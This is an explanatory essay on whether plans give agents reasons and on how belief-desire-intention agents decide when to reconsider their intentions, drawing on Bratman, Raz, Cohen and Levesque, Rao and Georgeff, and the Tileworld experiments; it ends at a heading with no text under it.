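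This view handles Ruth's misreading well, because the weather and her preferences favour the city, leaving nothing for her will to settle. On this view, the driver also gains a reason to take A. Brunero thinks a new version of the bootstrapping objection applies even here.

It is hard to say how long such a reason lasts. Suppose the driver has decided on A and then hears that B has become a minute faster. If his decision outweighs the minute, he ought to take the slower road just because he once picked it, which is the bootstrapping problem again. Chang could answer that the driver's given reasons no longer run out, so the reason he created lapses. But then the created reason never holds him to A when B gains even a trivial advantage. And if nothing has changed, he can presumably create a reason for B as easily as he created one for A.

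### Norms without authority

Raz holds that an agent's goals are not in themselves reasons to pursue them. Reasons to take a means come from the value of what it would achieve, whether or not anyone has adopted that result as an end. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career and has no interest in feeding her two-year-old child, but she still has a reason to buy food. On the same view, a murderer has no reason to buy poison, even if it would help him kill his victim.

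Raz must then explain why plans seem to have authority. Part of his answer is that people usually believe their ends are worth pursuing. They take what they believe to be the reasons for an end as reasons for the means, so they easily credit the plan with a force that comes from those reasons. He also thinks that something is wrong with a person who resolves to buy a car, knows that she must make an offer, and doesn't intend ever to make one. She isn't functioning properly as an agent, even if she is better off without the car. But her failure needn't involve a special norm connecting means and ends. A teacher who believes he should care about teaching well but doesn't may show the same weakness of will as one who cares but doesn't comment on his students' essays.

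Niko Kolodny doubts that anyone has reason to be coherent as such, and Bratman credits him with the complaint that coherence may be mere "psychic tidiness". On Kolodny's account, incoherence is usually a sign that the agent has made some other mistake. If Ruth has good reason to fly home, she is wrong not to book, and if she doesn't, she may be wrong to intend to fly. Because there is something to criticize either way, the incoherence itself looks like the fault. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of these broader doubts.

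Some of these explanations handle a case of Cullity's better than others. An agent believes he has decisive reason not to go to a concert on Sunday, because he has to prepare for a meeting. He decides to go anyway, and then is too lazy to book before the tickets sell out. He seems irrational both in deciding to go and in failing to book. He can't be mistaking the merits of the concert for the authority of his plan, since he thinks those merits are insufficient. Nor did he have good reason to book. Raz's idea that he is malfunctioning fits better, because it doesn't depend on the plan being good.

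Raz also allows that goals can affect an agent's reasons indirectly. A rare stamp gives a collector a reason to buy it that other people may not have. The marathon on 20 August matters much more to someone trying to run one every day that month than to someone running just one. Raz treats these as conditional reasons that everyone has but that apply only to people with the goal. The goal must also be worthwhile, so such reasons don't apply to the murderer. This may be enough to explain why someone who has chosen one of two equally good hobbies should favour activities that belong to it. It is much less helpful in explaining why the driver should take the chosen road, because choosing it doesn't give the journey any new significance.

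### Beyond usefulness

Suppose Ruth has decided to go to the coast, nobody is relying on her, and she can change her mind without losing anything. If she compares the options again and finds the city better, her earlier decision gives her little or no reason to go to the coast. The coherence norms require her to arrange the trip or drop it, so she can satisfy them by dropping it. Bratman's appeal to self-governance gives her at most a slight reason to continue, provided that she values governing her life over time. His appeal is most plausible where the options are nearly equal and repeated switching would leave her with nothing finished.

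The claim that plans constrain an agent even when they aren't useful is plausible for coherence but weak for persistence. An agent can be at fault for having an incoherent plan even when the plan is useless, but it doesn't follow that the agent has a reason to carry it out. If an agent sticks to its plans more firmly than coherence requires, there must be another source for this, such as how it decides when to reconsider.

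## How does a belief-desire-intention agent work?

Anyone who builds a planning agent has to specify exactly when it will reconsider its plans. Bratman and colleagues sketched a design in 1988 that later writers call IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It is a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent, a program organised around stored beliefs, desires and intentions.

### The parts of IRMA

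IRMA has four stores of information. Two of them hold the agent's beliefs and its desires. A third, the plan library, holds recipes, which are beliefs about what actions would achieve what results in what conditions. The fourth holds the agent's intentions, structured into the plans it has actually adopted. (Someone can know a recipe for an omelette without planning to make one.)

Four processes use these stores:

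- The *means-end reasoner* takes a plan with a gap in it and proposes ways to fill the gap.
- The *opportunity analyzer* proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, such as a chance to satisfy a desire or a threat to avoid.
- The *filter* checks whether each proposed option is compatible with the agent's plans. It also contains the *filter override*, a quick test that can let an incompatible option through.
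- *Deliberation* weighs the options that reach it and produces new intentions.

The agent always deliberates about a compatible option. It deliberates about an incompatible option only if the option meets one of the override's conditions, and then it also reconsiders the intention that the option conflicts with.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot earns points for delivering things in an office building. At 9:20 it is on the ground floor with a parcel worth 5 points, which it intends to take to the third floor by 9:30. A late parcel earns nothing. The robot has not yet chosen a route.

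The means-end reasoner finds two recipes for getting to the third floor, the lift and the ramp. Both are compatible with the plan, so both go to deliberation. The lift takes seven minutes with the usual wait, but it is often full, so the robot has an 80% chance of arriving on time. The ramp takes eight minutes and gives it a 90% chance. If deliberation compares expected values, the lift is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the ramp 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot forms the intention to take the ramp.

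Before it sets off, three messages arrive, and the opportunity analyzer turns each of them into an option.

- *An envelope* needs collecting from the third floor at any time that morning. The robot can do this after it delivers the parcel, so the option passes the filter, and deliberation adds it to the plan.
- *A letter* worth 6 points is for someone two minutes away who leaves at 9:25. Going there and back would take four minutes, which leaves too little time for either route, so this option is incompatible with the plan.
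- *A contract* worth 9 points has to reach another building, 20 minutes away, by 9:40. This is incompatible too.

Suppose the designer has set the override to let through any option worth over 2 points more than the current delivery. The letter is worth only 1 point more, so the filter discards it. The contract is worth 4 points more, so it goes to deliberation. But the robot has only a 40% chance of delivering the contract on time, so its expected value is 3.6, less than the parcel's 4.5. The robot has therefore reconsidered its plan but doesn't revise it, and it starts up the ramp.

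The override led to a worse result both times. It made the robot waste time on the contract, and it kept the robot from considering the letter, which was worth 6 because the robot was certain to deliver it.

If the robot finds the ramp closed, it has to give up its intention to use the ramp. It still intends to deliver the parcel, so the means-end reasoner searches for another way up. If the robot can no longer deliver the parcel at all, it has no larger plan to repair. But it still has the desire that led it to adopt the plan, and it may deliberate again when another opportunity comes along.

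The compatibility check must also be quick. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with actions the agent already intends. They accept that a quick filter may be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

### The general loop

Payne (2013), in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of lecture slides, builds up a more general loop for BDI agents. In plain words, it runs as follows:

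```
beliefs := initial beliefs
intentions := initial intentions
repeat forever:
    sense the world and update beliefs
    options := generate options from beliefs and intentions
    intentions := filter the options
    plan := find a plan for the intentions
    while plan has steps left, and the intentions are
          neither achieved nor impossible:
        execute the next step of plan
        sense the world and update beliefs
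        if reconsider(intentions, beliefs):
            options := generate options from beliefs and intentions
            intentions := filter the options
        if plan no longer suits the intentions and beliefs:
            plan := find a new plan for the intentions
```

Payne reaches this version by correcting simpler ones. In an early version, the agent makes a plan and carries out every step without looking at the world again. This is a problem even if the agent deliberates perfectly, since the world may change in the meantime. Checking the plan after each step lets the agent replace a plan that has gone wrong. The condition on the inner loop stops the agent from pursuing a goal it has already achieved or that has become impossible. Logics of intention define such stopping conditions formally. The agent could also deliberate again after every step, but this takes a lot of computation,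 so the loop first runs a less demanding test called `reconsider`.

The general loop differs from IRMA in two ways. Its filter chooses between competing options as well as screening them, whereas IRMA leaves that choice to a separate deliberation process. `reconsider` also runs before the agent has generated any new options, whereas IRMA's override tests a particular option that another process has already proposed. In the general loop, the robot would have to decide whether to reconsider its intentions before it had identified delivering the letter as an option.

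### Ready-made plans

The loop doesn't specify how the agent finds a plan. One method is to build it from single actions, as in STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. Each action in STRIPS has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. A sequence of actions is a correct plan if every action's preconditions hold when the agent performs it and the goal holds at the end. The planner must search for such a sequence, which can take a long time.

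The Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, relies on plans that programmers write in advance. *Planning Agents* describes PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky published in 1987, as the first BDI architecture to be implemented. Each plan in its library has a goal, a context in which the plan applies, and a body that sets out what to do. The body can include goals as well as actions. For example, a robot's plan for delivering a parcel might be to pick it up, achieve the goal of being on the right floor, and hand it over. When the robot reaches the middle step, it looks for a plan with that goal and a context that currently holds, such as one for using the lift when the lift is working. The delivery plan is therefore partial in Bratman's sense, even though programmers wrote every piece of it.

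IRMA has a plan library too, but its means-end reasoner uses the recipes to work out subplans. In PRS the library determines the options, and, as Payne points out, an agent with no plans has no options. This makes the agent quick, but it may have nothing useful to do in a situation its programmers didn't foresee.

AgentSpeak, a programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, works in a similar way. Each plan has a triggering event, a context and a body. When an event occurs, such as the arrival of a new belief or goal, the interpreter finds the plans with that trigger and adopts one whose context holds.

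The developers of PRS applied it to diagnosing faults in the space shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that turned the shuttle in orbit. OASIS, a later system in the same tradition, estimated landing times and sequenced aircraft for landing in trials at Sydney airport. According to Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, most BDI systems still use predetermined plans, though researchers increasingly combine these systems with machine learning, including language models.

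### Why the override has to make mistakes

The override saves effort only if it requires less computation than the deliberation it might prevent. Cariani also concludes that if an agent needs deliberation at all, its override can't perfectly predict what deliberation would decide. If the override let through only options that deliberation would go on to choose, the agent could skip deliberation and adopt whatever the override let through.

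Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible results with a robot called Rosie, who repairs computer equipment. She sets out to fix a faulty display, assumes the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a new tube. The table shows six things that might happen when she arrives.

| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | She turns it up, which is much cheaper than a new tube |
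| She could repair the old tube, which would be slightly better | Yes | She repairs it, but deciding took more time than the change was worth |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would soon fail again | Yes | She replaces it as planned, so the thinking was wasted |
| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | No | She loses nothing |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers and easy to compare | No | She misses a worthwhile change |
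| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | She was right not to stop |

In Payne's simpler classification, reconsidering is optimal whenever it leads the agent to change its intentions. Rosie's decision to repair the tube would then count as a success, although she would have done better to replace it and go on to her next job.

No setting of the override avoids every bad result. A stricter setting makes Rosie waste less thought but miss more worthwhile changes, and a looser one does the reverse. The best setting depends on what is at stake. If tubes are expensive, she may do well to reconsider whenever she learns of an alternative to replacing one. If one new tube is much like another, she should probably ignore the spares.

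Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its override, raising the thresholds if too much of its deliberation is fruitless and lowering them if it misses too many opportunities. The first adjustment seems easier, because an agent can count the times it deliberated and changed nothing, but it doesn't know what it would have decided about options it discarded. To find out, it would have to deliberate about some of them anyway.

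### Three rules for the override

The 1988 paper doesn't specify what the override should test. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, tested a version of the design in a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles. Their override lets an incompatible option through when

points of the alternative − points of the current goal > *v*,

where *v* is a number that the designer chooses. The delivery robot used this rule with *v* = 2.

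Cariani objects that this rule is too closely tied to one task. Suppose an agent is trying to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 99 and is on its way to a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole opens up close by. Filling the nearer hole would get it to 100 sooner, but an agent following the rule ignores that hole because it is worth fewer points. Even an agent that only wants the highest score might do well to fill the nearer hole on its way to the other.

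A more general rule would compare how desirable the options are overall, and let an alternative through when it is better by more than some threshold. Cariani raises a minor problem and a serious one for this rule. The minor problem is that a difference of 20 units of desirability means nothing without a scale, just as a difference of 20 degrees means nothing until we specify Celsius or Fahrenheit. The designer can solve this by setting the threshold relative to a scale. The serious problem is that the override would save the agent little or no work. An agent can often read off the points for an option, but it has to work out how desirable the option is overall, and that is most of what deliberation involves.

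His own proposal is to compare options one feature at a time, using only features that the agent already knows or can estimate very cheaply. The override lets an alternative through if there is at least one such feature *i* for which

value of the alternative on *i* − value of the current intention on *i* > the threshold for *i*.

Each feature has its own threshold. The rule compares an alternative only with an intention that settles the same question, such as which delivery to make next. If the agent's plans don't yet settle it, the override doesn't apply to the alternative, and the agent can consider the question in the ordinary way when it becomes relevant.

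The table applies all three rules to the delivery robot, with thresholds chosen for illustration. The parcel is worth 5 points, takes eight minutes to deliver and has an expected value of 4.5.

| Alternative | Points: over 2 more | Desirability: over 1 more | Cariani: over 2 more points, or over 5 minutes nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter: 6 points, 2 minutes away, expected value 6 | Discard (1 more) | Reopen (1.5 more) | Reopen (6 minutes nearer) |
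| Contract: 9 points, 20 minutes away, expected value 3.6 | Reopen (4 more) | Discard (0.9 less) | Reopen (4 more points) |

The desirability rule gets both cases right, but only because the robot has already worked out its chances of delivering each item on time. Cariani's rule uses only the points and the distance to make the robot deliberate about the letter. But it also makes the robot deliberate about the contract, because it ignores how far the contract has to go.

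This could happen often. Suppose the person two minutes away is also waiting for a leaflet worth 1 point. The leaflet is six minutes nearer than the parcel, so the robot stops to deliberate about it, although swapping the parcel for the leaflet would obviously be a bad exchange. The more features the override tests, the more likely a poor option is to do well on one of them. The designer can raise the thresholds, but then the robot may miss the letter.

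Cariani doesn't test the rule in simulations, though he says someone should use them to compare it with its rivals. He also leaves open how to choose the features and thresholds. For the agent with 99 points, he suggests treating progress towards 100 as a separate feature. This gives the right result, but if a designer can add a feature whenever the rule goes wrong, it is hard to say what would count against the rule. A fair test would have to fix the features and thresholds in advance, then count the worthwhile changes the agent misses and the time it spends on options it rejects.

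He also suggests that an agent could use a rough model of its preferences for the override and its actual preferences for deliberation. The override might then take little computation even when the preferences are complicated. But if the model left out something the agent cared about, the override would miss any alternative that was better only in that respect, however much better it was.

### Maximizing inside the loop

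Bratman and colleagues don't say how deliberation should weigh options, so a BDI agent may maximize expected value over the options that reach deliberation, as the delivery robot did. In JAM, a PRS-type system that Payne describes, programmers can attach utilities to plans, and the agent selects the goal with the highest value.

The delivery robot differs from a continuous maximizer because it never compared the parcel with the letter. How often it skips such comparisons depends on the override threshold, *v*. As the designer lowers *v*, more incompatible options reach deliberation, and Pollack and Ringuette allow *v* to be minus infinity, which lets them all through. If deliberation gives no extra weight to what the robot already intends, the robot will switch whenever it finds a better option, as a continuous maximizer would. It would still store beliefs, desires and intentions separately,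 but its intentions would no longer exclude any option from deliberation.

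## How do logics define intention as choice with commitment?

A BDI program usually gives up an intention once the agent has achieved it or can no longer achieve it. Logicians have tried to state such conditions exactly, so that they can prove what follows from different kinds of commitment. The standard starting point is *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), which defines intention in terms of belief and goal by specifying when an agent may drop a goal.

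### Worlds for belief and goal

Their logic represents both attitudes with possible worlds. Each world is one complete course of events, past and future. Ruth doesn't know whether it will rain at the weekend, so it rains in some of the worlds that fit her beliefs and not in others. She *believes* whatever is true in all of these worlds. She chooses some of them, such as those in which she goes to the coast, and her *goals* are whatever is true in all the chosen worlds. Since she chooses only from worlds she thinks possible, she can't have a goal that she believes to be impossible. But anything she believes to be inevitable is also true in every chosen world, so Saturday's sunrise is one of her goals. This sense of "goal" is very weak, so the rest of the definition has to add what else intention requires.

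### From goal to intention

Creel (2005) restates the definitions in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. The notation here leaves out the agent's name. BEL p means that the agent believes p, and GOAL p means that p is a goal. ◇ means "now or at some later time", □ means "now and always", and ¬ means "not". LATER p, short for ¬p ∧ ◇p, means that p is false now but will be true.

An *achievement goal* is a goal that the agent believes it has not yet reached:

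```
A-GOAL p  =  GOAL (LATER p)  ∧  BEL ¬p
```

A *persistent goal* adds commitment:

```
P-GOAL p  =  A-GOAL p  ∧
             BEFORE [BEL p ∨ BEL □¬p] [¬GOAL (LATER p)]
```

BEFORE A B means that if B ever comes true, A comes true first or at the same time. So the agent doesn't stop aiming at p until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. Cohen and Levesque call this commitment *fanatical*. Ruth's trip could be a persistent goal, but so could the sunrise, which she will keep expecting until she sees it.

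An intention to perform an action *a* is a persistent goal about what the agent itself does:

```
INTEND a  =  P-GOAL [DONE (BEL (HAPPENS a))? ; a]
```

The question mark indicates a condition that must hold at that point, and the semicolon means "and then". The agent is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing it was about to do *a*. This excludes both the sunrise and accidents.

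Intending a result, such as being at the coast, takes a longer formula:

```
INTEND p  =  P-GOAL ∃e DONE [ BEL ∃e′ HAPPENS (e′ ; p?)
                              ∧ ¬GOAL ¬HAPPENS (e ; p?) ]? ; e ; p?
```

Here the agent is committed to having done something, *e*, that led to p. Beforehand, it must have believed that something it was going to do, *e′*, would lead to p, and its goals must not have ruled out *e* leading to p. Because *e* and *e′* can differ, Ruth can intend to reach the coast before she has chosen between the plane and the train.

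Fanatical commitment can be absurd. In *GROVE*, Leask imagines a Mars rover that is preparing to deposit rocks in a collection bin when its wheels slip and one of the rocks falls in. The rover didn't believe it was about to deposit the rock, so it hasn't carried out its intention to do so. Depositing it is still possible, since the rover could take the rock out and put it back. A fanatically committed rover would therefore still aim to deposit a rock that is already in the bin.

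Cohen and Levesque's *relativized* persistent goal avoids this by adding a reason, q:

```
P-R-GOAL p q  =  A-GOAL p  ∧
                 BEFORE [BEL p ∨ BEL □¬p ∨ BEL ¬q] [¬GOAL (LATER p)]
```

The agent may now also drop the goal when it believes that q is false. If q is that the rock still needs to go into the bin, the rover can leave the rock where it is once it believes this is no longer true. The reason q can also be another intention. For example, Ruth may drop her intention to book a hotel when she gives up her trip.

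### The filling and the pain

Suppose a woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. She doesn't intend the pain, since she won't look for another way to hurt herself if the filling turns out to be painless. A logic of intention should distinguish what an agent intends from what she only expects to follow from it, and getting it to do so is known as the *side-effect problem*.

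In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the pain is one of her goals in the thin sense that it occurs in every world she has chosen. She has the filling in all these worlds, and they fit her belief that it will hurt. But the pain need not be a persistent goal, which she could drop only if she believed that she had achieved it or never would. Suppose that the dentist offers her an anaesthetic and she comes to believe that the filling won't hurt. She then drops the goal of pain, although she hasn't felt any and doesn't believe that she will never be in pain again.

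This explanation seems right, but the definition captures only part of it. The BEFORE clause concerns what the agent actually does, not what she would do if her beliefs changed. Suppose that she isn't in pain now, nobody offers her an anaesthetic, and the filling hurts as expected. She then aims at future pain, in the thin sense, until she believes that she is in pain, which meets every condition for a persistent goal. By this definition, whether she is committed to the pain depends on whether someone later offers her an anaesthetic, which is surely the wrong result. Creel notes that Cohen and Levesque admitted their solution was imperfect.

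### Singh's objections

The computer scientist Munindar Singh published a critique of the theory in 1992. His best-known objection, which Creel sets out, concerns a theorem about when persistent goals come true. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. An agent has p as a persistent goal.
2. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent pursues a goal for ever, so at some point it drops this one.
3. By definition, it must by then have believed either that p is true or that p never will be.
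4. Suppose that it never believes that p is impossible. Then it must have believed that p is true.
5. Suppose also that whenever it believes p, it is right. Then p does come true.

Singh imagines having the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never gives up hope and never wrongly believes that Kohl has made it, the theorem implies that Kohl will get there, even if neither of them does anything about it. The problem comes from combining the second step with the third. Real people often drop goals because they lose interest, but the definition forbids that, so the harmless assumption that everyone eventually drops their goals becomes a guarantee of success.

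He also showed that an agent can't intend to do what it has just done, since the agent must believe an achievement goal is false. In Creel's example, an agent jumps for a ledge, misses, and lands where it started. It obviously should jump again, but it can't intend to because it has just jumped. Creel's remedy is for agents to intend actions together with their outcomes. The agent has not yet both jumped and come within reach of the ledge, so it can intend that.

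Another objection is that an agent can't have several intentions at once unless it knows which it will complete first. Creel answers by allowing a weaker kind of intention when the agent hasn't yet settled on a precise plan.

Engineers found the theory useful despite these faults. Creel mentions an industrial robotics application and STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of agents, and points out that Cohen and Levesque meant their logic as a specification for designers, not as something for agents to reason with. But Singh, as Leask reports, made a more general objection, that Cohen and Levesque had merged what it is to have an intention with the separate matter of the policy for giving one up. The dentist case supports him. Whether someone intends something now shouldn't depend on how she stops intending it.

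### Intention as a basic attitude

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and adds separate rules for how long an intention lasts.

Their possible worlds are trees with one past and many futures. Ruth's beliefs about the weekend might consist of two trees, one wet and one dry, because she is uncertain about the weather. Each tree has a branch for the coast and a branch for the city, which are her choices. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one path through the tree from now on, and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them.

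For every world that Ruth believes possible, there must be a goal world that is the same tree with some branches pruned. For every goal world, there must be an intention world formed by pruning that goal world. So she can intend to go to the coast only if going is one of her goals and she believes it is an option, but she needn't believe that she will succeed. Another axiom requires that if she intends to do a basic action now, she attempts it. The logic records success and failure separately, because a thief who tries and fails to rob a bank leaves the world in a different state than if he had succeeded or stayed at home.

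This approach solves the dentist problem more completely. The woman may also have goal and intention worlds that aren't pruned from any world she believes possible, and in one of them the filling may be painless. Pain is then not true in all her intention worlds, so she doesn't intend it, even if she always believes that fillings hurt. But this solution explains less than Cohen and Levesque's. It lets her intend the filling without the pain by adding a world she thinks impossible, whereas Cohen and Levesque at least tried to connect the difference between the two to what would make her change course. It also leaves some unwanted intentions in place. Rao and Georgeff's agents still intend every logical truth, so Ruth intends that it will either rain on Saturday or not.

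### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff define three strategies for an agent that intends p to come true eventually. Let I stand for that intention, INTEND(inevitable ◇p). "A U B" means that A stays true until B is true, or forever if B never is.

```
Blind:          I → inevitable [ I U BEL p ]
Single-minded:  I → inevitable [ I U (BEL p ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p)) ]
Open-minded:    I → inevitable [ I U (BEL p ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p)) ]
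```

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer believes success is an option. An open-minded agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

Suppose three delivery robots, one of each kind, each intend to get a parcel to a third-floor office, this time with no deadline.

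| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:22: the lift breaks down, but the ramp is open | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 9:25: the sender cancels the delivery | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it, if the cancellation removes the goal |
| 9:30: the office closes for good | Keeps it | Drops it | Has already dropped it |

If a colleague had carried the parcel up at 9:23 and the robots had seen it arrive, all three would have been free to drop the intention.

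Combining these strategies with the rules that link the attitudes has odd results. Any robot that intends to deliver the parcel must believe that delivery is an option. Because the blind robot keeps its intention, it must go on believing that it can deliver the parcel, whatever evidence it sees at 9:30 that delivery is impossible. The single-minded robot must keep delivery as a goal even after the sender cancels. The open-minded robot stops only if the cancellation removes its goal, and the axioms don't specify what removes a goal. If it kept the goal, it would behave like the single-minded robot.

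Rao and Georgeff match single-minded commitment to Cohen and Levesque's fanatical kind and open-minded commitment to the relativized kind, both on the condition that the agent's beliefs are true. They also describe a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means. A robot using this strategy would stop if the sender cancelled, but wouldn't switch from the ramp to the lift while the ramp was still usable.

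Their logic is still partly open to Singh's objection about Everest, because it too has an axiom that every intention eventually ends. They use this axiom to prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, but they acknowledge that the proof works whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. They therefore add a more useful theorem, which shows that a single-minded agent will come to believe that it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs about reaching its goal after each action. These conditions are reasonable only in a world without surprises.

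### Intentions in a database

None of these strategies specifies what should happen to the rest of a plan when the agent drops one part. Yoav Shoham proposed treating an agent's beliefs and intentions as entries in a database that must stay consistent. Leask reviews the work that followed. As in STRIPS, each intended action has preconditions and effects.

Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues distinguished *strong* beliefs, which don't depend on what the agent intends, from *weak* beliefs, which do. Ruth strongly believes there is a flight on Friday. Because she intends to take it, she weakly believes she will be at the coast on Saturday. She also intends to have dinner there on Saturday, and being at the coast is a precondition for that.

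Suppose the airline cancels the flight. Ruth's strong beliefs change, so she has to give up her intention to fly. She then loses the weak belief that she will be at the coast, which was the precondition for dinner. She can restore consistency by cancelling the dinner or by taking the train. If she had instead decided not to go, her weak beliefs would have changed in the same way, but she would have kept her strong belief that the flight exists. Revising an intention should never lead an agent to revise its strong beliefs, since the airline's timetable doesn't depend on Ruth's plans.

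The distinction also helps with the Little Nell problem. A hero intends to rescue Nell from a railway track and therefore believes that she will be safe, so he concludes that she doesn't need rescuing and drops the intention. If he separates his weak beliefs from the rest, he can see that his belief in Nell's safety is a weak one, which he would lose as soon as he dropped the plan.

Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham call a database *coherent* if the agent's beliefs allow the preconditions of all its intended actions to be true together, a condition close to Bratman's strong consistency. This requires only that events could turn out in some way that makes the plan possible. Marc van Zee and colleagues found faults in this definition and the accompanying axioms. Their version attaches times to beliefs and allows one intended action to bring about the precondition of another, as Ruth's flight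 does for her dinner.

Coherence doesn't settle whether Ruth should cancel the dinner or take the train. John Grant and colleagues add a test of value. They call an agent *strongly rational* if its beliefs and intentions are consistent and no other feasible set of intentions would have a greater net benefit, defined as the value of the desires satisfied minus the cost of the actions. Revising a strongly rational state must produce another one. This test settles Ruth's choice, but if every revision must leave her with the best available set of intentions, she comes close to being a continuous maximizer.

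### Permission to drop and reason to check

Cariani classes the logics of Icard and others as accounts of how to revise a plan, not when to reconsider it. Cohen and Levesque and Rao and Georgeff come closer to explaining when, but only in terms of attitudes the agent already has. When Ruth's forecast worsens on Thursday, the trip to the coast is still possible. If it is also still her goal, none of the three strategies lets her drop it. An open-minded Ruth may drop the trip once it is no longer her goal, but that depends on whether she reconsiders, and the axioms don't settle whether she should.

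Reasoning in these logics takes no effort. Agents believe every logical truth and everything that follows from their beliefs, a feature known as *logical omniscience*. Rao and Georgeff recognize the problem and mention a weaker semantics that would partly relieve it. But even if an agent missed some consequences of its beliefs, the theory would need a separate account of when looking for them was worth the effort. The logics leave out Bratman's first reason for making plans, which was that thinking takes time. So a designer can use these logics to work out what a committed robot should do once it believes that the ramp is closed, but not how often it should stop to check.

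### Learned agents

The axioms are hardest to apply to agents that have learned their behaviour, because such agents may have no stored intentions. Agiollo and Omicini repeat a complaint by Ricci and colleagues about "eliminativism", the tendency of people who build agents from learned models to treat concepts such as belief and intention as unnecessary. In their view, this weakens the engineering of such systems, even if it makes them quicker to build.

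Another approach infers intention from behaviour. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops measures to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. Theměasures apply to agents in Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to new states with given probabilities. *Agency* is roughly how much the agent's choices could have changed the chance of an outcome, such as a collision. The *intention quotient* is roughly how close its choices came to making that outcome as likely as possible.

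The dentist example is a problem here too. If the filling is the patient's only source of pain, making the filling as likely as possible also makes the pain as likely as possible, so she would score as highly for intending the pain as for intending the filling. The thesis also examines how agents behave in counterfactual scenarios, which may offer a way to separate the two. If the patient accepts an anaesthetic when one is available, that is good evidence that she did not intend the pain.

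## When does sticking to a plan pay in a changing environment?

The logics leave open how often an agent should stop to check its plan. That presumably depends on how long thinking takes and how quickly the agent's surroundings change. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued that an agent's assumptions may go out of date while it deliberates, but didn't measure how much this matters. Researchers began to measure it with simulated agents in the 1990s.

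### Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette built Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes, and it has to go around obstacles. A hole may cover several squares, and the agent gets the points only when it has filled every square with a tile. Holes, tiles and obstacles keep appearing and disappearing while the agent is working.

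The experimenter decides how fast this happens and how much the holes differ in points and difficulty. The experimenter also controls how the agent reasons, for example by setting the threshold for its filter override. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

When their agent deliberates about a hole, it can estimate the hole's value as follows:

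```
value = points / (distance from agent to hole
                  + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles it needs)
```

The agent counts the tiles nearest the hole. It doubles their distances because it has to go out to each tile and push it back. If there aren't enough tiles, the value is zero.

Suppose a hole worth 12 points is three squares away and needs two tiles, which lie two and four squares from the hole. Its value is 12 / (3 + 4 + 8) = 0.8. Another hole, worth 6 points, is two squares away and needs one tile, which lies right next to it. Its value is 6 / (2 + 2) = 1.5, so the agent should fill this one first. But the override compares only points, so with a threshold of zero, an agent already on its way to the 12-point hole would discard the 6-point hole without making this calculation.

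The first experiments didn't show a clear benefit from filtering. Pollack later acknowledged in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that the original Tileworld gave agents very little to deliberate about, since filling holes was their only kind of goal. Estimating a hole's value takes a few additions and a division, so an agent that skips this step saves hardly any time and may miss a better hole. A fair test of commitment needs a world in which deliberation takes long enough to be worth skipping.

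### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, made thinking take a set amount of simulated time. They also simplified the world by removing the tiles, so that an agent filled a hole just by reaching it. Holes still appeared at random and disappeared after a while. The agent always knew where every hole was and spent no time finding out.

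They measured an agent's *effectiveness*, its score divided by the most it could have scored. If holes worth 1,000 points appeared during a game and the agent filled holes worth 400, its effectiveness was 0.4. Dividing by the maximum makes games comparable even when one happens to have more holes than another. Each data point came from five games.

Kinny and Georgeff varied the speed at which the world changed and set planning times from 0.5 to 4. They compared three agents:

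- a *bold* agent, which made a new plan only when it reached the end of the old one;
- an agent that made a new plan after every four steps;
- a *cautious* agent, which made a new plan after every step.

When planning was slow, the bold agent was the most effective. Its advantage shrank as planning became faster, and in fast-changing worlds the more cautious agents matched it.

People often remember the experiment for a simpler contrast. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) summarises it as showing that bold agents do better in fairly static worlds and cautious agents do better in highly dynamic ones. This summary omits planning time, which a designer needs to know to tell how fast a world has to change before caution works better. It also omits Kinny and Georgeff's last result, which is probably the most useful one.

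The bold agent in the first comparison ignored everything that happened while it was carrying out a plan, so it kept walking to its target's square even if the target disappeared. Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned as soon as its target disappeared but otherwise kept to its plan. It was more effective than the more cautious agents in every condition they tested, including the fast-changing worlds where caution had seemed to be an advantage.

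In fast-changing worlds, the cautious agents did well against a bold agent that kept pursuing targets that no longer existed. The bold agent only needed to notice when a target had disappeared, so the result doesn't show that an agent in such a world should keep reconsidering its plans.

### An example by hand

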